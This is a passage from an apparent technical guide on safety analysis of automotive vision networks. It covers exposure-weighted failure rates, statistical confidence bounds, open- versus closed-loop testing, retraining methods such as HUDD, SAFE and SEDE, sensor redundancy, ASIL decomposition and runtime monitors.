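Engineers cannot take the 0.5% from their test set, because its mix of images may differ from the mix on the road, as it did for the closed-eye network. To estimate the failure rate on the road, they measure the failure rate fₖ under each condition k and weight it by wₖ, the condition's share of real driving:

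failure rate on the road = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … 

With an invented test set of 100,000 images, the calculation looks like this:

| Condition | Test images | Failure rate | Share of test set | Share of driving | Contribution on the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow on the face | 100 | 80% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4 points |
| Night | 10,000 | 6% | 10% | 20% | 1.2 points |
| Everything else | 89,900 | 3% | 89.9% | 79.5% | 2.4 points |

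The average failure rate is 3.4% on the test set and 4.0% on the road. The share of driving in each condition can come from recorded drives, weather records and calculations of the sun's position.

Each image with a shadow gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, which magnifies any error in the measured failure rate. With only 100 images, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 71% to 87%. The formula also assumes that the images within each condition resemble those on the road. If the 100 images show only two drivers, they are weak evidence of how often the network fails on other faces.

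No weight can make up for a condition that is missing from the test data. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) used a public test set for steering networks that consists of 5,614 frames from a single video. The video lasts less than five minutes and shows only sunny weather, so testing on it cannot show how often a network fails in rain.

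### How many trials are enough

Once engineers have treated a condition, they may test it again and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that still leaves a 5% chance of this is the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05 = 2.996. A few failures raise the bound quickly:

| Failures seen | Upper bound | Upper bound for 300 trials |
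|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 1.0% |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 1.6% |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 2.1% |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 3.5% |

Sixty trials without a failure are enough to show that a failure rate of 80% has fallen below 5%, but showing that it has fallen below 0.1% takes about 3,000. The same calculation applies to exposure. If a condition appears in none of 300 independently chosen drives, it occurs in at most 1% of drives, at 95% confidence.

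A project with 20 conditions needs more trials per condition, because each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong. To be 95% confident in all 20 together, engineers can allow each one a 0.25% chance of error. Since −ln 0.0025 is about 6, the bound becomes 6/n, and each condition needs twice as many trials to get the same bound.

The trials also have to be independent, and consecutive video frames are not. At 30 frames a second, 3,000 frames last 100 seconds and may show one driver in one kind of light. A single error can also persist across many frames. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) examines recordings in which one detector missed a car directly ahead for about 16 seconds and another reported a phantom vehicle for 19 seconds.

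If every clip has m frames and ρ is the correlation between frames of the same clip, then n frames are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent trials. For 30 clips of 100 frames without a failure, the bound is 0.1% if ρ is 0, about 5% if ρ is 0.5, and about 10% if ρ is 1. When there are no failures, the data give no way to estimate ρ, so the cautious choice is to count each clip as one trial. If all 30 clips show the same driver, they are still a single trial of whether the network works for different faces.

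### Testing the network alone and in the car

The failure rates so far come from model-level tests. In the car, the network's outputs can change what the camera records next, an arrangement called a *closed loop*. If a network steers the car slightly too far left, the next image shows the road from a position that may not be in the test set.

Ul Haq and colleagues measured how often the two kinds of test gave different results. They ran three publicly available steering networks through 90 simulated scenarios, which together covered every pair of values of 32 attributes such as weather, road type and headlights. In the model-level test, a network passed if its average steering error was below 2.5 degrees. In the system-level test, it steered the simulated car and passed if the car stayed within about one metre of the centre of its lane.

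| Network | Passed both | Passed only the model-level test | Passed only the system-level test | Failed both | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 | 46% |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 | 63% |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 | 60% |

The networks passed 194 model-level tests, but in 150 of these scenarios the car strayed too far from the centre. In one case the steering error stayed below one degree on every image, but the errors added up and the car drifted by more than 1.5 metres. Failing the model-level test was much more informative, since the car also failed in 74 of the 76 cases. The other two cases were close to the limits, and the car would have drifted further on a longer road.

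These percentages depend on the networks and on the chosen limits. The three networks failed 224 of the 270 system-level tests in the simulator, so almost any network that passed a model-level test was likely to fail the matching system-level test. The limit of 2.5 degrees is also lenient. It assumes a car travelling at 30 km/h, which takes 2.7 seconds to drift one metre at that angle. A car at 60 km/h takes half as long. Ul Haq and colleagues report that halving the limit still left many disagreements. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) cites two other studies which found that average prediction error is a poor guide to how a driving network performs in the field.

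Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions under which the faster test could replace the slower one. After more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation, they had found no rule that could predict with more than 71% accuracy whether the two tests would agree.

A driver monitor does not steer, so its errors do not build up in this way. Its system-level test has to include the warning timer, the driver's reaction and the network that crops the eyes from the image.

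### Weighting errors by their consequences

System-level tests are slow, so researchers have tried to make model-level scores reflect danger. An ordinary score treats a missed parked car 50 metres away in the next lane like a missed car 10 metres ahead. Kaul and colleagues instead calculate how hard the car would have to brake. For a stationary object at distance R, with speed v and reaction time t, this is

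a = v² / (2 × (R − v × t))

A car travelling at 50 km/h with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds must brake at 2.7 m/s² to stop for an object 40 metres away, which is classed as moderate braking. For an object 20 metres away, it must brake at 6.1 m/s², close to an emergency stop. The score for a missed object is the hardest braking needed while the detector misses it. The score for a phantom object is the average braking multiplied by its duration, which gives the speed the car would lose for no reason.

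In a test of three detectors on two public driving datasets, 65% to 93% of the errors scored below the thresholds for critical errors. The scores also reversed the ranking of two detectors on one dataset. CenterPoint reported more phantom cars than AB3DMOT (40,172 against 36,239), but its phantoms called for a third less braking because they did not last as long.

High scores need checking. About 90% of the missed cars with critical scores on that dataset were outside the car's own path, typically by more than 20 metres. The program checked whether a collision was physically possible but ignored lanes. The worst phantom has a score of 200 m/s (720 km/h), more speed than any road car could lose by braking, because the formula keeps adding up braking that never changes the recorded car's motion. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the scores to choose which errors to examine, but say they are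 not suitable for safety certification.

Other metrics have the same aim. *EPSM* (2025) scores object and lane detection together, because mistakes in one can make mistakes in the other more dangerous. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) compares its metric with the collision rate in closed-loop simulation. An assessor should ask for such a comparison before accepting any weighted score as evidence of safety.

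### When one network does everything

An *end-to-end* driving network takes camera images and returns a planned path or steering commands. It may not output a list of pedestrians to check, so engineers have to define failure by behaviour, such as a collision or leaving the lane. To cluster the failures, they must also decide how many seconds before a collision to look for the images that led to it. Comparing the planned path with a human driver's is a weak substitute. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that this comparison penalises other paths that are just as good.

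Exposure is also harder to estimate, because the network's steering can affect how often a condition occurs. Low sun occurs whatever network is in the car, but if the network lets the car drift towards the kerb, the camera will record the road from near the kerb more often than it would with a human driving.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published model-level and closed-loop results for driving networks. It uses rank correlation, which is 1 if two scores put the networks in the same order, −1 if the order is reversed and about 0 if the scores are unrelated. Across seven networks, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path barely predicted the closed-loop score. The paper reports a correlation of −0.36, but its printed values give −0.14. With so few networks, neither differs reliably from zero.

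A newer model-level score, which combines collisions, staying on the road, comfort and progress, correlated much better with the closed-loop score, at 0.90. That estimate comes from only eight networks, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.98.

The closed-loop score also penalises slow driving, so this result does not show that the newer score predicts accidents. SafeDrive had the best results of the eight networks for avoiding collisions and staying on the road but came only fifth in the closed loop, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its caution. The collision part of the model-level score correlated only 0.45 with the closed-loop score. A safety analysis should therefore count closed-loop collisions separately.

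*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) accepts model-level scores only as supporting indicators. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* calls for at least one test on real recordings and one closed-loop test in which other traffic reacts to the car.

### When a vision-language model drives

Some experimental systems use a vision-language model to plan the route through traffic or to advise the software that does. Engineers can ask such a model whether there is a pedestrian ahead. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) investigates why models small enough to run on a car's computer get such questions wrong.

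The researchers rendered sets of images that differed in only one respect, such as whether a pedestrian was present. They then trained a *linear probe*, a very simple classifier, to distinguish these images using the model's internal activations. If both the probe and the model fail, they call the model's error a *perceptual failure*, because the information has not reached the model's last layer in a usable form. If the probe succeeds but the model gives the wrong answer, they call the error a *cognitive failure*.

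Both kinds occurred. InternVL3.5 did little better than guessing when asked which blinker was on in a truck five metres ahead, while the probe was almost always right. But the probes had difficulty detecting a pedestrian's walking direction in all of the models. They detected the presence of a pedestrian almost perfectly at up to 20 metres but less reliably at 30 to 50 metres. A car at 50 km/h covers 30 metres in about two seconds, so engineers should include distance in the description of any unsafe condition for such a model.

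The evidence for cognitive failures has weaknesses. Each probe was trained for the exact question with 400 images per answer. The models did not have this training, which may partly explain the gap between the probes and the models. The models also only answered questions and did not drive. Theodoridis and colleagues repeated only two of their eight tests on real photographs, with 168 and 52 images, all of pedestrians about five metres away.

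Whether a failure is perceptual or cognitive doesn't change the risk estimate, since the car fails to recognize the pedestrian either way, but it can change the remedy. Theodoridis and colleagues suggest improving the part of the model that processes images for perceptual failures, and changing how training links images to words for cognitive ones. A model with additional training on driving scenes showed broadly the same patterns as the general-purpose ones, so more driving data alone may not correct either kind of failure.

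## Retraining the network and checking the result

If the training set barely covers a condition, the obvious fix is to collect more images of it and retrain the network. Images are easy to collect, but people usually have to label them. HUDD and SAFE use the failure clusters to choose which new images to label, while SEDE uses its rules to render new images that come with labels.

### How HUDD selects new images

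Fahmy and colleagues describe these steps:

1. Engineers collect a large pool of unlabelled images. The pool for the gaze network held 72,500.
2. HUDD computes each image's heatmap and its distance to every failing test image. It provisionally assigns the image to the cluster that contains the closest one.
3. HUDD fills each cluster up to a cap, starting with the images closest to a known failure. If an image's cluster is already full, HUDD tries the next closest cluster in the following round.
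4. Engineers label the selected images.
5. HUDD duplicates random images in the smaller clusters until every cluster is as large as the largest one.
6. HUDD trains the network further, from its current weights, on the original training set plus the new images. Keeping the original images helps to prevent the network from getting worse at what it already does well.

The cap is necessary because every image is closest to some cluster, even if the network interprets it correctly. With a selection factor s, which the researchers set to 0.3, it is

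cap = test images × s × (1 − accuracy) × (failures in the cluster / all failures)

For the gaze network, 132,630 × 0.3 × (1 − 0.9595) gives about 1,611 images in total. The cap for a cluster with 300 of the 5,371 failures is 1,611 × 300 / 5,371, or about 90. The cap is always 30% of the cluster's size, because the number of test images times (1 − accuracy) is the number of failures.

HUDD actually selected 1,615 gaze images, probably because it rounds up for each cluster. Duplicating images brought the total to 4,192, or 262 in each of the 16 clusters, so an image in a cluster of 90 appears about three times. One round of selection and retraining took about ten hours.

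### What the cap assumes

The formula assumes that the network fails as often on the pool as on the test set, and that the causes of failure occur in the same proportions in both.

The published counts contradict the first assumption, so either the assumption was wrong in these experiments or the printed counts are wrong. For one comparison, the researchers labelled random samples from each pool and counted the failures. The head-pose network failed on about 13 of 481 images (2.6%), compared with 56% of its test set. The gaze network failed on 156 of 1,615 (9.7%), compared with 4% of its test set. Across the six networks, the two rates differ by factors of 1.7 to 21.

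If the pool contains few failures, engineers label many images that the network already handles. Attaoui and colleagues point out that HUDD also fills a cluster's quota when the pool contains no similar images. Engineers can avoid some of this labelling by looking through the selected images first.

The second assumption matters more for safety. Because the cap depends on the number of failures, a rare condition gets few images however dangerous it is. A cluster of 20 gaze failures gets six images, and duplication then repeats each about 44 times. This gives the condition more weight in training but adds no new faces or lighting, and the network may memorise the six images. If the risk estimate ranks such a condition near the top, engineers should raise its cap or collect more images of it.

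Neither HUDD nor SAFE searches for conditions that the test set lacks. Attaoui and colleagues exclude images far from every cluster because these would not improve accuracy on the test set. If the pool includes drivers with scarves over their mouths and the test set does not, those images may stay unlabelled. Labelling a few dozen of the most distant images takes little work and could reveal unknown conditions.

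### Gains with and without the clusters

SAFE selects about as many images in total as HUDD but assigns each image in the pool to the DBSCAN cluster with the nearest core point. It divides the total among the clusters according to how many pool images each cluster received, then takes the images closest to a core point.

Fahmy and colleagues compared HUDD with two baselines that label equally many images, chosen at random from the pool. One retrains on all of them and the other only on those that the network gets wrong. These are average accuracies over ten repetitions:

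| Network | Original | Better baseline | HUDD | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 95.95% | 95.80% | 96.23% | 96.74% |
| Closed eyes | 88.03% | 92.33% | 94.41% | 96.29% |
| Head pose | 44.07% | 66.73% | 68.13% | 69.58% |
| Facial landmarks | 44.99% | 73.83% | 75.23% | 79.17% |
| Traffic signs | 81.65% | 92.73% | 93.03% | 93.47% |
| Eyeglasses | 84.12% | 96.67% | 97.04% | 97.14% |

HUDD raised the landmark network's accuracy by 30.24 points, but random selection raised it by 28.84. Across the six networks, HUDD's margin over the better baseline was 0.30 to 2.08 points. The researchers also report an effect size that estimates how often one run of HUDD beats one run of a baseline. It was 0.60 against random selection on the landmark network, so an engineer who retrains only once would get a more accurate network from random selection than from HUDD's clusters about four times in ten.

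The experiment has no control in which the network is trained for longer without new images. If the printed counts are right, the second head-pose baseline added only about 13 different images, each repeated some 55 times, and still gained 22.66 points, so much of the improvement may have come from the extra training.

SAFE beat HUDD by 0.10 to 3.94 points. Its largest lead was on the landmark network, for which it also used more labelled images (659 against 502). On the eyeglasses network, the difference was not statistically significant. SAFE had sorted that network's failures into only two clusters, so a large gain can occur even when the grouping explains almost nothing.

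All these accuracies come from the same test sets whose failures formed the clusters. The training did not include the test images, but HUDD and SAFE chose new training images that were similar to them, so the gains could be smaller on images from another source.

### Retraining with rendered images

SEDE renders 50 new images for each cluster that has a rule. Fahmy and colleagues combined these with all the photographs from the earlier training and a random 5% of its rendered images. They retrained each network three times and kept the version with the best test accuracy. For comparison, they followed the same recipe with images selected by HUDD and with random rendered images:

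| Network and simulator | Original | Random images | HUDD | SEDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks, simple simulator | 80.06% | 77.41% | 79.94% | 86.14% |
| Head pose, simple simulator | 51.65% | 44.33% | 45.80% | 56.15% |
| Head pose, detailed simulator | 51.03% | 55.57% | 60.65% | 69.68% |

SEDE's largest gain was 18.65 points, about nine more than HUDD's on the same network. Tested on photographs, SEDE beat the better alternative by at least six points on all three networks, a much wider margin than in the HUDD study.

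The other two methods made two of the three networks worse. The researchers suspect the simple simulator rarely produces difficult images unless something steers it towards them, so easy images dominated the retraining. Discarding 95% of the old rendered images may also have removed difficult ones. The researchers advise using at most about twice as many rendered images as photographs, but their own head-pose sets had three times as many.

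Keeping the best of three versions by test accuracy makes every gain over the original network look somewhat larger than it is. This affects the comparison between the three methods less, because each had the same advantage.

### What a higher average can hide

All three studies judge the retrained networks by their overall accuracy. With HUDD, the gaze network's failures fell from 5,371 to about 5,000. Retraining may have corrected about 371 images and caused no new failures, or it may have corrected 1,900 and caused about 1,529 new ones. The totals also don't show whether retraining corrected the images with barely visible pupils.

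A *regression* is a failure that the old version of the network did not have. In 2025, retraining with ORBIT's pictures caused regressions in the Mars network, making it worse on the images it had handled best. The background correction in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failure* had similar side effects in 2026.

To find regressions, engineers need to run the old and the new network on the same images and compare the answers one by one. The images should cover every condition on their list, including those they did not try to treat. They must not include any images used for training or selection, and should show people who appear in neither set. SEDE's rules are convenient for rendering such images.

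Suppose a supplier retrains the gaze network to deal with shadows and tests it on 1,000 fresh images per condition, with these invented results:

| Condition | Failures before | Corrected | New failures | Failures after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow on the face | 800 | 650 | 10 | 160 |
| Gaze near the line between middle and bottom | 300 | 90 | 20 | 230 |
| Downward gaze with a lowered eyelid | 120 | 20 | 90 | 190 |
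| Face to the front, even light | 15 | 5 | 6 | 16 |

The total number of failures falls from 1,235 to 596, but in the third row, which describes a driver reading a phone, the failure rate rises from 12% to 19%. The 90 new failures are worth clustering and inspecting separately, since they may share a cause that none of the old clusters contained.

Two training runs on the same data can produce networks that fail on different images, so some changes after retraining happen by chance. Retraining once without the new images shows how many chance changes to expect. This run is also the control that the HUDD study lacks.

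### A rule for release

Engineers should write the release rule before they see the results, or they will be tempted to adjust it to the network they have. For the gaze network, it could require that:

- each treated condition meets its limit at the upper confidence bound, and not merely on average;
- no other condition gets worse by more than one percentage point, unless the safety engineers have repeated its risk estimate and accepted the result;
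- someone has inspected every cluster of new failures;
- the network, in the form that will run on the car's chip, still meets the requirement on consecutive misses.

The network in the table breaks the second requirement, and its 16% failure rate in shadow may well break the first.

Each set of fresh images can be used for only one decision. If the network fails the check and the engineers use the results to plan the next training run, those images have become development data, and the next version needs a new set. Testing many versions on the same images also makes it more likely that an inadequate one will pass by chance. If each inadequate network independently has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of three passes is 14%.

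### Changing a few weights instead

Retraining adjusts all the weights, so some researchers have tried to repair particular failures more directly. Attaoui and colleagues describe two such methods. AI-Lancet locates the part of an image that causes the error, identifies the neurons that respond to it, then flips or fine-tunes those neurons. Apricot trains several networks on subsets of the data. It moves the faulty network's weights towards those of the better-performing networks and away from those of the worse ones, then retrains the faulty network on the whole training set. Apricot's accuracy gains were below 2%.

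A third method, MODE, looks for faulty neurons but uses them to select images for retraining. It reached 89% on the eyeglasses network, compared with about 97% for HUDD and SAFE. The 89% is MODE's published figure, used because its program is not available.

This kind of repair could suit a supplier who has to correct one serious failure shortly before delivery. It doesn't shorten the check on fresh images, because even a small change to a few neurons can cause new failures elsewhere. AI-Lancet and Apricot also don't explain why the network failed, so the engineers still need a description of the unsafe condition to know which images to test.

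### When more training cannot help

Three of the gaze clusters that Fahmy and colleagues describe need a remedy other than more images: eyes looking at the middle of the circle, closed eyes and unlikely face positions.

HUDD also selects new images for these clusters, because it does not use what engineers found when they inspected the clusters. People would then spend time labelling eyes that fit none of the eight directions, and the network would learn from arbitrary labels. It is better to remove such clusters before selection starts.

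Adding a missing class requires changing the labels and the last layer of the network. A program can relabel rendered images. The researchers identify an eye as looking at the middle when two points in the simulator's data are less than 11.5 pixels apart. People have to relabel photographs by hand. The warning logic also has to change to handle the new ninth class.

A hidden pupil is a different problem, because a correct label exists but the image may not show enough to determine it. More training on such images teaches the network to output whichever gaze direction is most common among them. Adding a "gaze not visible" class would at least let the rest of the system treat the gaze direction as missing.

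If engineers are unsure whether more images would help, they can retrain once with half of the new images and once with all of them, then compare the failure rates for that condition. If the rates are about the same, labelling more images will probably help little. Engineers can skip this experiment when the sun blinds the camera, because the images lack the information the network would need to learn the distinction.

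## Redundant sensors, runtime monitors and limits on use

When the sun drives every pixel around the eye to its maximum value, no amount of training can recover the pupil. The car has to get the information from another sensor, or notice that it is missing and manage without it. The right measure depends on why the network fails and on whether the car can detect the condition while driving:

| Kind of unsafe condition | Example | Suitable measure |
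|---|---|---|
| The image lacks the information | Sun shining straight into the lens | A second sensor based on different physics |
| The image has the information, but retraining has not helped enough | A bag in a child seat | A second sensor |
| The car can measure the condition while driving | A head turned by more than 60 degrees | A monitor for this condition |
| Nobody has described the condition yet | A scarf over the mouth | A detector of unfamiliar images, with modest expectations |
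| The condition builds up slowly and lasts | Fog or nightfall | A limit on use, or a handover to the driver |

### Adding a second sensor

*Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* suggests retraining a seat-monitoring network that misreads bags in child seats, and adding radar if retraining doesn't work. Radar can distinguish a child from a bag by detecting the chest movements of breathing.

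The benefit depends on how the car combines the two sensors. Suppose each misses 1 child in 100, independently of the other. If the car warns when either sensor reports a child, the warning fails only when both miss, which happens in 1 case in 10,000. But every bag that the camera mistakes for a child still causes a false alarm. If the car warns only when both sensors agree, the radar suppresses these alarms, but a miss by either sensor prevents the warning. This happens in about 2 cases in 100, twice as often as with the camera alone. A compromise would be to let the radar overrule the camera only after a minute without movement.

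Emergency braking involves the same choice. If either sensor alone can trigger the brakes, false detections from both sensors cause braking, so the car brakes unnecessarily more often than it would with one sensor. Engineers should therefore test the combined system on long recorded drives without obstacles as well as on scenes with obstacles.

### When both sensors miss together

The figure of 1 in 10,000 assumes independence. Suppose a blanket with a foil lining hides the child from the camera and blocks the radar, and this happens in 0.5% of cases. Each sensor still misses 1 child in 100 overall, so about half of its misses now have this shared cause. The chance that both miss is

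0.005 + 0.995 × 0.005² ≈ 0.005

or about 1 in 200, which is 50 times worse. Improving either sensor in other conditions would barely change this, because the blanket alone accounts for nearly all the joint misses.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, express the effect through the correlation ρ between the errors of two components. If each fails with probability p, both fail with probability

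p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

For p = 1 in 100, this gives:

| Correlation of errors | Both fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 0.25 | 1 in 390 |
| 0.5 (the blanket) | 1 in 200 |
| 0.7 | 1 in 140 |

They also measured a correlation of 0.71 between the errors of two small networks that classified the same handwritten letters. Different designs or starting weights hardly changed the correlation, but separate training data lowered it to about 0.58. When five networks each received an image of a digit from a different angle, the average correlation fell to about 0.25. At least one of the five was right on 97% of the digits, compared with about 99.9% if their errors had been independent. A camera and a radar differ more than two views of a digit, so their errors may be less correlated, but a supplier has to show this.

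Engineers need about 38,000 pairs of results to show directly that the correlation is no higher than 0.01, according to Gottschalk and colleagues' formula. Testing the combined system for a joint failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes only about 30,000 trials, so there is little point in measuring the correlation first.

A more practical approach is to list what could impair each sensor and look for overlaps. *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space* (2025) reports that bad weather can degrade camera and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) together, while radar keeps working. Different causes can also coincide. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) describes a fictional system in which hidden objects impair one sensor and dense traffic impairs the other, but cars also hide each other more often in dense traffic.

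Engineers can test the overlaps by injecting the same disturbance into both sensors at once. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) published a toolkit in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* with 94 kinds of disturbance for cameras, lidar and radar, each at four severity levels. Their examples show how the disturbances appear in recorded data but don't measure how many objects a detector then misses. They also point out that software that combines sensors can mask a degraded one without identifying it. A car may then drive for months with a single working sensor, so the test should also check whether the car reports the loss.

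### Why ASIL decomposition demands independence

ISO 26262 rewards redundancy through ASIL decomposition. Designers replace one requirement with two redundant ones and assign them to separate elements, which they may then develop less rigorously. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) lists the permitted splits:

| Original level | Permitted split |
|---|---|
| D | C(D) + A(D), or B(D) + B(D) |
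| C | B(C) + A(C) |
| B | A(B) + A(B) |
| Any | The original level + QM |

In an example from *A Compositional Approach to Creating Architecture Frameworks* (2022), the camera of an emergency brake might not reach ASIL B. The designers add a lidar with its own detection software, so the camera and lidar branches each need only ASIL A(B), where the letter in brackets is the original level.

According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), two elements that share an ASIL must be sufficiently independent, and each must meet the original requirement. A seat radar cannot detect where a driver is looking, so it cannot share the ASIL B of the distraction warning. A second camera could share it, but low sun may blind both cameras. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains that if the elements are not independent enough, both keep the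 original level. The supplier then has to develop two components at ASIL B instead of one.

The rule makes sense because less rigorous work leaves more mistakes in each element, which is tolerable only if mistakes in the two elements rarely coincide. The scope of ISO 26262 Part 9 therefore includes the analysis of dependent failures as well as decomposition. *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (2025) reproduces a similar provision from ISO 21448, which allows lower validation targets where harm requires functional insufficiencies in several elements, again subject to independence.

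Some designers would rather add networks than sensors. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) proposes using three or more networks with different models, training data and development teams, but notes that each network may still need the safety measures of the original ASIL. Results from Gottschalk and colleagues suggest that differences in training data matter more than differences in model.

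### Three kinds of runtime monitor

A runtime monitor checks the network's input, internal values or answers during driving and signals when the car should not trust an answer.

One kind looks for unfamiliar images. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built a simple one for a network that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft:

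1. For every training image, compute the brightness, the colour saturation, the entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges.
2. Fit a curve to the distribution of each property.
3. Set limits that cut off the most extreme values, such as the outermost 1%.
4. In operation, reject an image if any of the four properties lies outside its limits.

Another kind estimates uncertainty. With a method called Monte Carlo dropout, a monitor for the gaze network could work like this:

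1. Run the network ten times on the same image, each time with different neurons switched off at random.
2. Count how often each direction wins, and divide by ten to get its share p.
3. Add up −p × ln p over the directions. The result is 0 if all ten runs agree and 0.90 if they split six, three and one.
4. Reject the image if the result exceeds a limit, which engineers choose on separate images so that false alarms stay acceptable.

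At 30 images a second, this takes 300 runs of the network a second. It also misses errors about which the network is consistently certain. When Gottschalk and colleagues sorted letters by how certain two networks were, the errors in the more certain half almost always coincided, with correlations of at least 0.96. *TRIM* (2026) points out that if an object detector overlooks a pedestrian, there may be no detection whose confidence a monitor could check.

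Plausibility checks over time look for changes that cannot happen. For the head-pose network, a check could have these steps:

1. Compare the head angle with that in the previous image.
2. If it has changed by more than 30 degrees, treat the new value as implausible. That would be 900 degrees a second, faster than people turn their heads.
3. Keep using the last plausible angle for up to three images.
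4. If the new values persist, report the head angle as unknown until the readings have been steady for half a second.

Such a check can catch errors that flicker, but not those that persist. It would have missed the phantom vehicle that lasted 19 seconds in Kaul and colleagues' recordings, except perhaps when the vehicle appeared and vanished.

### What monitors catch, and what they reject

Dario and colleagues compared their detector of unfamiliar images with two other monitors. A domain monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angles are within the specified range. A behaviour monitor records the values in the network's last layer for correct detections in training, and rejects detections whose values lie outside the recorded ranges. The network failed on 20% of 2,212 test images. Converted into shares of the failures and of the correctly interpreted images, the published results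 are:

| Monitor | Failures caught | Correct images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | 23% | 20% |
| Unfamiliar images | 20% | 19% |
| Behaviour | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would reject the same share of failures as of correct images. The domain monitor and the detector of unfamiliar images did hardly better, and with this number of images the small differences could be due to chance. Only the behaviour monitor clearly distinguished failures from correct answers. Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement each other, since their gains nearly add up, but the gains of random filters would too. They acknowledge that the monitors reject too many good images to be used in safety-critical systems.

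On test images with medium blur, the detector of unfamiliar images caught every failure, but only because it rejected every image, including the 58% that the network had interpreted correctly. On test images with medium distortion from simulated frosted glass, it caught just 16% of the failures and rejected 22% of the correctly interpreted images.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, studied images that look familiar but still cause failures. Their network detected people in everyday photographs from the same collection as its training images. They scored each monitor by how often it rates a random failing image as more suspicious than a random good one, so guessing gives 50%:

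| Monitor | Familiar photographs | Unfamiliar styles and weather |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM (unfamiliar images) | 52.5% | 52.4% |
| ViM (unfamiliar images) | 53.3% | 66.2% |
| KNN (unfamiliar images) | 54.3% | 68.9% |
| KGFP (trained on failures) | 92.9% | 80.3% |

KGFP, their own method, compares the detector's internal values with those of DINO, a general-purpose image model, and learns from examples in which the detector did or did not miss a person. With the limit set for 5% false alarms, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the photographs that KGFP accepted, 65.5% in those accepted by the best of the three other monitors, and 64.3% in all photographs.

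Part of KGFP's lead comes from its training on labelled failures, which the other three did not have. A simpler monitor that used the same labels reached 69.1%. Zimmermann and colleagues count a photograph as a failure if the detector misses a single person in it, so KGFP may have raised the share of people found partly by rejecting crowded scenes, which matter a great deal for driving. In bad weather, that share rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%. The researchers also claim about 85% on unfamiliar images in their conclusion, but their results average 34.2%.

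Even a false-alarm rate of 5% is high for a car, because at 30 images a second it produces about 5,400 false alarms an hour. The system can be set to react only after several alarms in a row, but this won't filter out false alarms that share a lasting cause. Drivers learn to ignore a system that keeps reporting problems, so engineers should measure false alarms per hour on complete drives rather than per image.

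### Turning an unsafe condition into a monitor

If engineers already know that the gaze network fails on heads turned far to the side, they can monitor the head angle directly:

1. Choose a signal that does not depend on the gaze network, such as the head angle from a depth sensor.
2. Measure the gaze network's failure rate at each head angle, and find the angle at which it exceeds the requirement, say 60 degrees.
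3. Subtract the sensor's error. If it can be 5 degrees off, the monitor should react at 55.
4. Require the angle to persist for five images, and switch back only below 50 degrees, so that the monitor does not flicker.
5. Decide what the car does. Here it can ignore the gaze network and start the distraction timer from the head angle alone, because a driver with his head that far to the side is probably not watching the road.
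6. Test the monitor on heads just below and just above the limit, with different faces and in different light.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) advises keeping machine learning out of such a guard and separating the guard from the component it checks. If the guard were a head-pose network using the same camera, a shadow on the face could mislead both it and the network it checks.

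A brightness monitor is simpler still. It reports the gaze as missing if more than, say, 30% of the pixels around the eye are at the maximum value for five images in a row. The detector of unfamiliar images also measures brightness, but it takes its limits from the training set rather than from the network's failures. It therefore accepts overexposed images if the training set contains many of them, even though the network fails on them, and it rejects slightly dim images that the network interprets correctly if the training set contains none. Dario and colleagues' domain monitor had a similar weakness because its limits came from the specified landing path.

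With a specific monitor, engineers know the reason for each alarm and can confirm the monitor's detection rate by testing. The monitor does not cover conditions that nobody has described, so engineers may still want to add a general detector.

Rare conditions make false alarms hard to avoid. Suppose a shadow lies on the driver's face in 0.5% of driving time, and a monitor flags 90% of the images with the shadow and 1% of those without it. It flags 0.45% of all images correctly and about 1% wrongly, so more than two-thirds of its alarms are false. This may be acceptable if the only response is to ignore the gaze estimate for a moment, but not if the response is a loud warning.

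### Narrowing the domain or reducing the function

A carmaker can also exclude a condition from the operational design domain. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) gives the example of allowing automated cars only in sunny, dry regions, which lowers the exposure to hazards on snow. Under ISO 26262, lowering the exposure from E4 to E3 lowers the ASIL by one level. But the car has to enforce the limit, because an instruction in the owner's manual does not prevent people from driving into fog. If a fog detector switches the function off, the safety argument must cover the detector too.

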